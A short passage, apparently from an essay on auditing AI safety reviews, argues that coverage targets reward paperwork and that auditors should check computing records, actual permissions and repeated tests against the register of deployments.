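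Coverage figures may reward paperwork, and neither tiered review nor confidentiality addresses that problem. Reviewers with a target to meet may write shorter reviews, and safety researchers may spend their time filling in forms instead of testing models. Equifax's well-documented failure suggests that this danger is real, and adding more documents would make it worse. The best protection is to have auditors spend most of their time on evidence that the reviewers did not write, such as computing records, actual permissions and repeated tests. A company that can do only one of these checks should compare the register with its computing records, because auditors cannot sample the review of a deployment that nobody has listed.
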